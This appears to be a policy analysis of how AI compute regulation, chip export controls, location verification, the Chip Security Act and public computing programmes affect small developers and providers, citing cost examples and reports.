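A revenue test protects a small company even if it trains a large model from scratch. But it can also exempt a well-funded one such as Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up founded in 2024, which had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. A legislature could close this gap by also counting annual spending on compute, so that the rules would cover a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training but still exempt developers with low revenue and modest compute spending.

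Capability tests come closest to measuring what worries governments, but they can burden small companies. If the original model scores above the limit, the rules would cover every company that fine-tunes it, even one that only teaches it to summarise invoices. Regulators could apply the rules only to developers whose changes raise the score substantially. A public institute could also run the tests for free, since a $50,000 test would add about a quarter to the cost of the start-up's $190,000 project.

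Mozilla asked BIS in 2024 to update its thresholds at least every six months, partly to keep the reporting rule focused on leading models. Whether thresholds rise or fall matters more to small developers than how often they change. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and review it periodically. That would help a European start-up planning a $20 million training run. But better algorithms give regulators a reason to lower thresholds.

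The law could hold each training run to the threshold in force when the run began. A start-up would then not become covered partway through a run because the threshold had dropped, and the government would lose at most a few months of coverage.

### Who should do the checking?

Cloud providers already hold much of the information a government needs to find large projects. Ansari notes that their billing systems record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with what networking. Requiring providers to check those records could spare small customers from filing anything, though rules about testing and security would still have to apply to developers.

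Customers would still pay for the checks. In the earlier example of two cloud companies, which used assumed figures, compliance cost the small provider 3.9% of its revenue and the large one 0.4%. If each passed on the full cost, the start-up would pay about $5,400 more for $140,000 of computing from the small provider, or about $570 more from the large one. Both amounts are far less than the $50,000 cost of the start-up producing its own report.

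The start-up would lose more if a provider refused its order. Suppose it has a Chinese minority investor, and a lawyer would charge $10,000 to work out whether that matters. A provider that expects a 10% profit on the order would make at most $14,000 and would risk penalties if it got the answer wrong, so it may well turn the start-up away. The start-up would then have no way to correct a form or appeal to an official, which is a real disadvantage of moving the duty away from the developer.

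Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the full ownership check began at 10^24 operations, or about 700,000 H100-hours, the start-up could run its project ten times before anyone asked about its investors. A customer could avoid the check by renting smaller amounts from several providers, since no single provider would see the total. Providers could share their totals to prevent this, but that would give competitors information about their customers.

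Software might also help providers find training runs. Ansari reports classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Even with honest customers, a 5% error rate produces many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag about 48 training runs and 48 other jobs. Small customers could then have to explain ordinary work that was flagged by mistake.

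Congress has considered a much lighter approach for cloud providers. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026) reports on a June 2026 bill that would let them voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse. This would cost small providers almost nothing. But a provider that earns money from a suspicious customer has little reason to report that customer, so the bill would be a weak substitute for a licence requirement.

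Putting the duty on chipmakers involves the fewest companies. Nvidia can spread the cost of a tracking system over millions of chips, and its customers may not have to design anything. But a chipmaker knows much more about its first buyer than about the person who eventually uses the chip. It also has great power over small buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. No legislature set that condition, and a small provider can't easily buy elsewhere.

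### What location checks can establish

The most common proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back after one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip look further away than it is, but no signal can travel faster than light.

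Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's estimate that the location verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. The method also can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company renting chips in Johor would pass the location check, so the method helps against smuggling but does little about remote access.

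Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a smuggler who extracts a chip's key can fake its location, for example by having a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the location check against a well-resourced state. The check may still be good enough against an ordinary reseller, who would need skill and money to extract thousands of keys.

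Physical inspections need no new technology, but they suit large data centres much better than small ones because a visit costs about the same at any site. A $5,000 visit would add 50 cents per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $625 per chip at a university with one eight-chip server. A signal-based check would cost the university almost nothing once the software exists.

Nvidia already has such software, called Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of chips. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2% of the roughly 6 million AI chips that Epoch AI's figures imply Nvidia will make in 2026. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no starting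 date, and the signed reports work only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Smaller providers with older H100s may therefore need another kind of check.

A location check would save small buyers the most if it shortened the wait for a licence. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance. The company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped its customers get approval. BIS has not promised that it would, and without that benefit the check just adds another requirement on top of the licence.

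Scher and Thiergart discuss another technical limit that could exempt small sites from closer monitoring. An inspector could confirm that, say, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only very slow ones to the outside world. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a large training run spread over many sites. This looks feasible with small changes to existing technology and needs no access to the owner's code. However, the owner could no longer pool its chips with others for training, which is often how a university group gets enough compute for a bigger experiment.

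### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would write checks of this kind into law. As of 9 December 2026, it was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Act has moved through Congress in two forms, so news reports about its status are easy to misread.

The separate House bill, H.R. 3447, dates from 15 May 2025, according to its official record, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of the bill's action list, gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote. The action list ends with the committee's approval, so anyone who looks up only this bill could conclude that it has stalled.

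Instead, its supporters attached the proposal to the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) and Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) both report that the text includes the Act, though the committee's notice does not mention chips. According to Techkoll, a Swedish news site, the House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

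The version that the Act's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June shows how the system might work, though the December text may differ. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data centre chips exported to any foreign country or transferred within one. The department could choose among several kinds:

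- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- signed statements that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks that time a signal

The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to the hardware. It also does not apply to chips in the United States, so American start-ups and universities would have no new obligations. But a small company in Germany, which needs no licence for an ordinary purchase today, could have to accept tracking for the first time.

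The kind of check would matter a lot to such a company. Signed statements can come from American companies and their subsidiaries, or from anyone else the department judges reliable. Amazon could vouch for its own data centre in Frankfurt, but an unknown German start-up might have to host auditors or run the location software. The department could vary the requirements by region and company, so it could give small buyers the cheapest option. It would also have to tell Congress whether export controls could be relaxed for chips with these mechanisms. Relaxing them could eventually save honest buyers in Malaysia or Brazil much more than the checks cost them.

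Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the House committee's version because inspections are only one option and need only be "periodic", and because the deadline for basic checks is now a year instead of the original 180 days. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Surprise visits would catch more smugglers but be particularly disruptive for a start-up with two engineers and no compliance staff.

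Companies disagree about whether the checks are ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff had told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that tracking was feasible. Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool two weeks later supports his account, at least for the newest chips and for buyers who don't try to cheat.

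The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects BIS to need ten more employees and puts the total cost at $12 million through 2031. It expects the bill's mandates to cost the private sector less than $214 million a year, but that figure is a legal reporting limit, not an estimate. It also leaves out any new conditions for companies that need a licence, because nobody is legally entitled to one. The cost to a small exporter or its foreign customers is therefore still unknown.

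### Public computing programmes

A government can also give small developers compute without changing its controls. Because recipients have to apply, officials learn what they are doing. The main drawback is that this uses public money.

| Programme | Capacity | Price to users |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource, pilot | A few thousand H100 equivalents at its launch in 2024 | Free for approved projects |
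| California's CalCompute | None yet | Not set |
| EU AI factories | About 24,000 Nvidia chips in JUPITER, the largest machine, in 2025 | Free for start-ups and small companies doing research and innovation |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips of several kinds in 2025 | About 65 rupees an hour on average, or $0.75 |

These programmes are much smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has about a million H100 equivalents. JUPITER, a German supercomputer, has roughly 2.4% of that compute. The Indian chips would come to less than 4% even if every one matched an H100, and many do not. The American pilot started with well under 1%. None of these programmes could support a new competitor to the largest laboratories, but most small developers need far less compute than that would take.

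The National Science Foundation runs the American pilot with other agencies and technology companies. By late 2025, the pilot had supported several hundred research projects, mainly at universities. Start-ups can apply only if they have a federal grant, which excludes most of them. CalCompute may eventually be more open, but California's SB 53 only set up a group to plan it, with a report due by 1 January 2027. The state will build it only if legislators fund it.

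Europe gives ordinary start-ups the most help. Under the terms in force in 2025, a company could get up to 5,000 chip-hours through a quick application and up to 50,000 through a slightly longer one. At $2.74 an hour, the larger allowance is worth $137,000. The start-up in the example needs 70,000 hours, so it would have to compete for a large-scale allocation or pay for the remaining 20,000.

At the Indian rate, the same 70,000 hours would cost about $52,000 instead of $190,000. India has also given a lot of compute to a few companies. In 2025 the government allotted 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. At 40% of peak speed, that is enough for 2.5 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A generous public programme can therefore bring a start-up under reporting rules that it would otherwise have been too small to trigger.

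The government could afford larger programmes that give computing time to small projects. Giving 1,000 start-ups 70,000 H100-hours each would cost about $190 million at market prices, the same as renting the chips for one training run of 10^26 operations. It would take about 8,000 H100s running all year, which is too few to raise prices much, even though the government would be competing with everyone else for scarce chips.

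### Paying small owners to share a data centre

Scher and Thiergart's report also proposes paying people who own only a few chips to move them into large shared data centres. The idea comes from their work on international agreements to limit AI training. They worry that a state could secretly combine many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each for one large run, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centres. Moving chips into larger sites would leave inspectors far fewer places to visit. A million chips would occupy 2,000 sites if each held 500, but only 20 if each held 50,000.

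A small owner would keep its chips and avoid the cost of hosting inspectors. The payment could cover the move, and a large site may also have cheaper electricity and better cooling. The change might be small for a start-up that already rents space for its servers.

Moving to a shared site would be much harder for a hospital that bought its own server so that patient records never leave the building. Owners would also depend on the host for access and repairs, and the host could raise its fees once the payments ended. If the largest cloud companies ran the shared sites, small providers would be handing their machines to their competitors. A large site is also a more attractive target for thieves and saboteurs than 100 small ones.

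Under the remote access rule, BIS might add together all the chips in a shared building. Ten owners with Chinese customers, each renting out 100 H100s, could then need a licence that none of them would need alone.
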